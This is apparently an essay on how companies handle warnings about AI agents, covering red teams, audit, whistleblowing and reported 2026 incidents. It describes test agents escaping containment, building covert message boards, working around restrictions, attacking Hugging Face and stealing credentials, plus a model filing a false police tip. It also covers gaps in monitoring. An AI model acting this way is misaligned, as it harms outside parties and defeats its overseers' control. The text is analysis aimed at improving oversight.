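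Such a team can find a flaw before anyone has lost money, and can prove that it exists. A clerk who has noticed two odd payments may worry about lacking solid data, but a team that has made a copy of the agent pay €8,200 to the wrong account has evidence of the flaw.

The team is often less independent than it looks, because it usually reports to the security chief, and the owner may decide what it can test. An owner who fears disruption might exclude the payment system, and the team would then produce a reassuring report that doesn't cover payments. If the test takes place a week before launch, the owner has a strong incentive to call any flaw minor. The results also go out of date when the department connects a new tool.

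A company could reduce these problems by letting the team choose its own targets and send its findings to internal audit and the owner at the same time. The owner would still decide which flaws to fix first, but would have to sign a written waiver for any they chose not to fix. That would give the auditors a written record to check a few months later.

### Internal audit and board committees

Internal auditors can ask any department for its records, and they answer to the board. They can check whether the security team reviewed the 180 agents it reported, whether the analyst reads the logs, and whether anyone fixed the flaws that the attack team found. The security chief and the owner have little reason to volunteer bad news about this.

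However, auditors mostly work to a schedule. If they check the purchasing agent once a year, a permission added at a random time will go unreviewed for six months on average. They may also lack the technical knowledge to see that two individually harmless tools are dangerous together. And they can't switch the agent off, so a board or manager must still be willing to act on their warning.

The best data on internal oversight come from banks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each bank yearly on six facts. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The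 other two were whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

They compared this score with the bank's "tail risk" the following year, meaning the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. When the score was one standard deviation higher, tail risk was 5.4% lower in a comparison across banks (about 4.4% instead of 4.7%) and 13.2% lower when they compared each bank with itself over time (about 4.1%). Banks with high scores in 2005 and 2006 also came through the financial crisis better.

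A bank that becomes more cautious may reduce its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time, even if the officer didn't cause the reduction. Ellul and Yerramilli think this happens and is very hard to separate from the officer's own influence, but their further tests suggest it can't explain the whole result.

A chief risk officer is an executive within the bank, much like a security chief. Four of the six facts measure whether a bank has such an officer and what standing the officer has. So even if the officer does make the difference, the study supports giving the security chief more power at least as much as it supports adding someone outside the chain of command.

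Evidence on board committees is less encouraging. In *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) compared banks that had a risk committee before the financial crisis with banks that did not, and looked at what changed when banks added one between 2003 and 2018. They found no evidence in either case that a committee lowered risk. They argue that this is to be expected, because a good committee helps the board take the right amount of risk, which is sometimes more. A committee on AI might likewise conclude that the company was being too cautious with its agents.

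Stulz and colleagues also interviewed 20 chairs of risk committees, who thought it important to have direct access to the leaders of the risk team. The interviews gave little sign that holding these conversations without the chief executive caused serious tension. A board could therefore probably arrange for the security chief to speak to a committee privately a few times a year. The security chief would still depend on the chief executive for a job, but the chief executive couldn't edit the warning.

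Before anything goes wrong, boards may have to appoint people outside the chain of command to raise warnings. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks with the highest tail risk during Russia's 1998 financial crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards. Companies that have a bad year with their agents may not learn much from it either.

### Staff with a protected channel

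The clerk sees the odd payments without having to look for them. A protected channel lets the clerk report them to someone other than the team leader, anonymously if necessary, with a promise that the company won't retaliate. These protections address the fear of retaliation that keeps some people quiet, but not the belief that reporting is pointless.

Research on fraud suggests that ordinary employees are an important source of warnings. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers read roughly 800 news items per case to identify who first exposed it.

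| Who exposed the alleged fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Regulators outside the financial markets | 13% |
| News media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

The remaining fifth or so came to light in other ways. Dyck and colleagues think employees did well partly because they come across evidence in their normal work that an outside investigator would struggle to find.

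In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged that they were fired, pushed into quitting or given significantly different duties for exposing the fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave such employees legal protection, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it had any effect. Financial rewards seem to have worked better. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. These rewards are most common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

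These figures count only frauds that became public, so they leave out any that an auditor or a hotline stopped early. The method attributes the exposure of the fraud at the energy company Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee usually credited, who had warned the chairman privately. The study therefore shows who makes a problem public when a company hasn't dealt with it, but not who can best get the company to deal with it. Fraud also has a culprit who hides it, whereas nobody may be hiding the fact that an agent has too many permissions. That should make the problem less dangerous to report, but also less obviously worth reporting.

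Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports to hotlines at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and the amounts were smaller. In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), they reported from an earlier draft that hotline use one standard deviation higher was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over the next three years.

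A board that sees complaints about agents rise from 5 to 40 in a year therefore shouldn't assume that the agents have become worse, because staff may have started to trust the hotline. But the study can't show that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. More profitable companies and those with stronger corporate governance did use their hotlines more.

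A general hotline may be a poor fit for agents. Of the reports, 54.9% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 0.7% concerned accounting, although accounting was the reason the law required these hotlines. Reports about agents would probably be just as rare. A personnel officer who opens a message about a supplier's unfamiliar bank may not realise it is urgent, and the agent could make many more payments while the message waits. It would be better to send anything about an agent directly to the analyst who can stop it, with a copy to internal audit in case the complaint is about the security team.

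### Researchers, suppliers and customers

Companies often learn about intrusions from somebody else. In Mandiant's investigations during 2025, 52% of organisations first found evidence of the attack themselves, up from 43% a year earlier. Outsiders told 34%, and the attackers told the other 14%, usually to demand a ransom. Intrusions that outsiders reported had gone on for a median of 25 days, compared with nine days for those the organisation found. Outsiders can only be the first to report an attack if the organisation has missed it, so the longer median doesn't mean that they are slow.

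These were targeted attacks on organisations that called in Mandiant, so the figures probably leave out companies that noticed an attack quickly and dealt with it alone. They also cover intrusions of every kind, and few if any were attacks on AI agents. If the purchasing agent misreads an invoice and pays the wrong supplier, there is no intruder to detect, and the first to notice may well be the unpaid supplier.

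Outsiders can see what the agent does to them but not why. A supplier knows a payment is late. A researcher may know that the agent obeys hidden instructions but not what it can reach. Neither knows whom to tell. The researcher who found the flaw in Cline's agent reported it and got only a ticket number in reply. A company can fix much of this cheaply by publishing an address for such reports and giving one person a deadline for answering them. It could also tell the staff who answer suppliers' calls to pass on any complaint about a payment the agent made.

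Outsiders can go public without losing their jobs, which employees can rarely do. Cline removed its agent on the day the researcher published. In Dyck and colleagues' fraud study, journalists exposed 13% of the cases, or 24% when weighted by the size of the fines and settlements. But publishing a flaw also reveals it to attackers, so it is a poor first warning.

### What a separate unit doesn't know

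There are good reasons to distrust separate units. A reviewer who doesn't attend purchasing meetings may hear about a new tool weeks after the agent has started using it. Owners may avoid a slow reviewer, as some already avoid the security chief. Security staff may also become less careful if they expect the auditors to catch what they miss.

A recent dispute about OpenAI concerns this question. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the newspaper dated the disbanding to the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with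 separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks.

An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. When The Next Web added this denial on 18 August, the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report. Both accounts describe several senior people handling separate risks, and differ mainly on whether those people still make up a team.

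The Next Web gives the case for each reading. A central team can become a place where the company files warnings without acting on them, and its members may know less than the people who build the models. Spreading the work puts the analysis next to the engineering. But there may no longer be a single team that sees how the different risks fit together, and outsiders find it harder to know whom to hold responsible.

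Who is named on an organisation chart matters less than whether Jain, or anyone else, can stop a release when the heads of the product teams object. Specialists inside those teams have detailed knowledge, but they would have somebody independent to tell only if she has that power. OpenAI slowed down its next model in early August because of the model's cyber capabilities, so somebody there could still act on a warning, but the company hasn't said who made the decision.

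An ordinary company could try the same combination on purpose. A security analyst could work in the purchasing department and learn which suppliers it uses, while the security chief pays the analyst and judges their work. The analyst might gradually adopt the department's views, so it would make sense to rotate analysts every year or two. The analyst would also need a way to reach internal audit in case the security chief suppressed a warning.

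### What the rules require in December 2026

Six AI companies have promised to have both an internal team and an external auditor monitor the safety of their models. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and on 3 December they and the administration's AI task force agreed on its first deadlines. Each company has until 31 December to form the team and hire the auditor (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Further dates in January cover control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is voluntary, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

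The fraud study by Dyck and colleagues gives some idea of what to expect from auditors whom the companies choose themselves. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who didn't. But a clearer duty can make auditors more useful. After a new auditing standard in October 2002 gave them more responsibility for finding fraud, the share of cases they exposed rose from 6% to 24%. The standard may not explain the whole rise, because the scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom had just embarrassed the profession. Still, the usefulness of the six companies' auditors will probably depend a great deal on what they have to look for and whether they can report it to anyone besides the client.

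None of this applies to a security engineer at the purchasing company. The accord concerns the six companies' models, so nobody acting under it will check whether another company has given its agent too many permissions.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and it requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law applies only to companies that train the most powerful models, and only to staff whose job is to deal with critical safety risks. An engineer worried about a diverted payment meets none of these conditions. California's general labour law is more useful because it protects employees at any company who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of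 the law, including to a manager who can investigate it.

The European Union's whistleblower directive also covers ordinary companies. Those with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, including data protection and the security of networks and information systems. The EU's AI Act extends this to breaches of its own rules. An engineer who reports that the purchasing agent is leaking personal data would probably be protected, but one who reports that the agent could pay a fraudster might not be, unless the company also comes under EU cybersecurity rules or its country has extended the directive.

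US Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further than California's frontier law. It would protect people who report breaches of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, or an employer's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Because it covers the use of AI, it could help staff at companies that don't build models. But a risk to one company's finances would hardly count as a danger to the public.

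The engineer's protection therefore depends mostly on identifying a law that the company may have broken. At a listed US company, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act might apply if the company had told investors that its payments were strictly controlled when they weren't. But giving an agent excessive permissions often breaks no law until the agent does harm, and a warning is most useful before then. An engineer who gives that early warning may be protected only by the company's own promise not to retaliate.

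## What happened to the warnings at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By then, people and monitoring tools at OpenAI had detected signs of trouble at least four times, but the company did not stop the agents in time. Two employees had written to executives about poor monitoring, a team had seen agents using the internet without permission, and monitoring tools had raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July.

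Much of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report, both published on 26 August. Both are the company's own account, but they contain enough embarrassing detail to be useful. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they left their test environment and attacked outside systems, mostly in search of answers to the test.

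### From the first sign to the restart

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised "message board", where agents left notes for each other on a shared internal service. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't say in its account whom the team told, or whether the team could have stopped the agents.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders correctly traced it to a cybersecurity test and found, two weeks before the breach, that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test didn't need to stop. It isn't clear who received this advice or who could have overruled it.

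The agents carried on, and late on 4 July they overloaded the shared service and crashed it. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered. But on-call staff had identified the board eight days before the 5 July investigation, and another team had seen it in May.

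Without that information, the outage looked like a repairable fault in one service. It would otherwise have looked like the latest of several attempts by agents to work together to get around their restrictions, and repairing one service would have seemed a poor reason to restart. The repair cleared the message board only as a side effect, and by 8 July the agents had built a new one and were back on the internet.

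### How the breach came to light

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) says that Hugging Face reported the attack to the local police before it knew who was responsible. The company disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July.

The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were attacking its internal systems. They eventually read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports.

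On 19 July, an alert about that internal activity finally led OpenAI to stop the test. At first nobody connected the activity with Hugging Face. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI's staff therefore discovered the attack on Hugging Face only because their agents had also attacked OpenAI. The company announced its involvement on 21 July.

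Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said companies like OpenAI could analyse their agents' logs, which "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It ran this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the breach. Some agents had recognised the problem in writing. One called what the others were doing "clearly unethical" and declined to take part, but no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning, so the objection couldn't alert anyone.

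OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been plenty of time to stop a test, but the estimate may be too favourable because OpenAI had already used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring.

### What two employees had told executives

The earliest known warning came from two OpenAI employees. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that they emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time.

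OpenAI employees noticed a security problem and told people with the power to fix it, who decided that the release date mattered more. The employees got an answer, so "ignored" may be the wrong word for their warnings. The newspaper saw the emails, so there is good evidence of what the employees wrote. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the passage saying that no extra security measures followed, but that claim rests on the employees' word. Marcus thinks OpenAI should replace its management.

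The emails may not have been about the tests that led to the breach. But OpenAI later admitted that its monitors weren't running on those tests, which is close to what the two employees had complained about.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but acknowledged that it needs to improve its security work faster, according to 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the newspaper's story. In the same summary, employees say that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily decisions about security. That doesn't show that either of them received the emails. But if the description is right, an employee who disagreed with both would have had few other people in management to appeal to.

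Some outside researchers told the newspaper that they had found flaws exposing employees' internal messages and ChatGPT users' conversations, and that OpenAI at first dismissed their reports, much as Cline had dismissed the researcher who warned it. Pusateri said OpenAI acts promptly on such reports.

*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three people dismissed by OpenAI said the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the dismissals could deter colleagues from speaking up, because documenting a safety problem may require sharing sensitive information.

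In November, staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic accused their managers of putting the race to build better AI ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*.

### Tests with the safeguards reduced

OpenAI's main defence is that it was testing the agents with fewer safeguards than its customers get. The company wanted to learn the most its models could do, and it couldn't measure how well a model attacks software if the model refused to try. The model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. When the company later ran similar tests with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

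This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from a purchasing agent, but a weaker defence of how OpenAI ran the test. The company had to turn off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, but monitoring their reasoning wouldn't have made them less capable. Once a company removes a model's own restraints, it depends more on the barriers around the model and on somebody noticing when those fail.

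The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports four similar incidents at Anthropic, in which the company's models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to real systems. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic considers the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to their assigned exercises and never tried to hide what they had done.

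### Whether accidents are useful lessons

Some people see the Hugging Face breach as a lucky escape that taught the industry something. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", and Booth reports that many others do too. The immediate consequences were limited, and the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI paused some training, kept its largest training run on hold and extended its monitoring, steps it had been unwilling to take in response to two emails. Other companies may also have learned from the breach. Axios notes that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests.

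David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned and criticised this way of learning in *The Atlantic*. He argued that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing in scale as AI becomes more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

Robinson's point about scale is the more important one. If a company learns enough from each accident to halve the chance of another, but its next system could do three times as much damage, the expected loss still rises by half. Trial and error works well when the chance of an accident falls faster than the potential damage grows, and there is little reason to assume that for agents whose abilities are improving this quickly.

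OpenAI could also have learned from a smaller accident, the outage of 4 July, which harmed nobody outside the company. But it treated the outage mainly as a flaw in one service and restarted the tests within three days. A small accident is useful only if investigators find its underlying cause, and to do that here they would have needed the reports from May and June. Hugging Face had also never agreed to suffer harm so that OpenAI could learn from it.

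### OpenAI's new rules on who can stop a test

OpenAI admits that its handling of early signs contributed to the breach. In its blog post, it concedes a mistake by saying that some of them "should have" triggered an earlier response. In the technical report, it says only that they "could have", which can be true even if everyone made reasonable decisions at the time.

OpenAI is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and which teams must respond. The rules will also settle who can pause a test, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Putting these rights in writing should help whether or not the company still has a Preparedness team.

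OpenAI has also connected its monitors to a system that alerts safety, security and research staff at any hour about the most severe problems. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Staff therefore have to justify continuing rather than stopping. On 27 June, they apparently saw too little reason to stop the test, but the new rule would have called for a pause because they had just confirmed that the activity was real. It is also harder to blame someone for a needless stop if the rules required it, and fear of that blame was the main deterrent in the example of the responder.

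But agents can do a lot in 30 minutes. On 11 July, agents first obtained confidential information from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC and had shared working credentials with other agents by 05:04, 26 minutes later. The rule would have helped only if the alert had come while the agents were still preparing. OpenAI is working on tools that stop a test automatically when staff don't respond, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

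Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, independently assessed how the models behaved, and the security company CrowdStrike helped check key findings. But in late August OpenAI itself was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs. The safety committee of OpenAI's board oversees the company's safety practices, so it could press management for a clear answer about who made the decision on 27 June.

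### The false tip to Philadelphia police

One of the failures at Anthropic occurred on 18 July, when a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site contained no description of a suspect.

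Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A list of forbidden actions covers only those its author thinks of, whereas a technical block on submitting forms would have stopped the tip without anyone having to foresee it.

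The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, two days before the company published its report, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found that their site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so the site's filter prevented the harm, rather than anything Anthropic did. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Counted from the submission, the delay was 81 days. It is unclear how much of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the tip.

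If Anthropic was slow to notice, one reason may be that it was looking for something else. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors that searched past tests for models escaping their environments or using connections left open by mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 was allowed to use the web, so such a search would probably have missed what the model did. The case is a good example of a risk Anthropic had warned the US government about in March, that an agent can do harm with access it has been properly given.

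The report also describes a model that submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting, and models that exploited flaws in outside servers or got around restrictions to reach data that cost money. Anthropic says most of the cases involved "persistence", meaning Claude worked around an obstacle when it couldn't complete a task as given. OpenAI found the same tendency in the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

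Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. OpenAI had restarted its tests on 7 July after repairing the faults it knew about, without showing that it would notice new ones. Anthropic's condition is safer, because the next problem will probably involve a fault nobody has found yet.

### Which steps failed, and who might have helped

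A company that buys a purchasing agent shouldn't expect anything like the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI and Anthropic develop AI models, and OpenAI's agents were being tested with reduced safeguards. But the mistakes in handling warnings are more ordinary, and a finance department could just as easily lose track of what an analyst found eight days earlier.

| Warning or event | Step that failed | What might have helped |
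|---|---|---|
| Two employees' emails to OpenAI executives | Deciding | A direct route to the board's safety committee |
| Forbidden internet access, late May | Probably telling | A named analyst who receives every such report |
| Alert of 27 June | Deciding | A duty to pause until someone shows that it is safe to continue |
| Outage of 4–5 July | Telling, then deciding | A restart that needs the agreement of someone who has read the earlier reports |
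| False tip to Philadelphia police | Probably noticing, and perhaps telling | Someone who checks what agents send to outsiders |

The named analyst would probably have made the most difference at OpenAI. Someone who had received the May report, the June alert and the July findings could have seen that the agents kept finding ways around their limits. An independent reviewer would have done less good without the same information. Even if the restart had needed a signature from the board's safety committee, the committee might well have signed after hearing only that a service had failed and that engineers had repaired it.

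In the case of the emails, by contrast, the executives already had the warning. They wanted to release on time, so more information might not have changed their minds. The employees needed protection from retaliation and a way to reach someone who didn't have to meet the release date. Even then, a committee might have agreed with the executives, because a general complaint about monitoring is easier to put off than evidence that agents are already on the internet.

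The on-call staff are easy to judge too harshly, because everyone now knows which alert came before a breach. A fair judgement would also need the number of similar alerts that came to nothing. If the staff had looked into 300 that year and all of them had been harmless, letting the test run would have been an understandable mistake. Their advice is still difficult to defend, because they had confirmed that the agents were moving through the network, and stopping a test doesn't leave suppliers unpaid. It does delay results that the company may need for a release, and OpenAI's executives had already told two employees that they disliked delays.

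The people who ran the test, in effect the agents' owner, were more likely than the security team to know which tasks no OpenAI model had ever solved. There were 198 of these among the test's 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board during the breach. OpenAI worked this out during its investigation, but the scores presumably existed before the breach. The people who ran the test could have removed those tasks, or told the security team which agents were most likely to start looking for another way to complete them.
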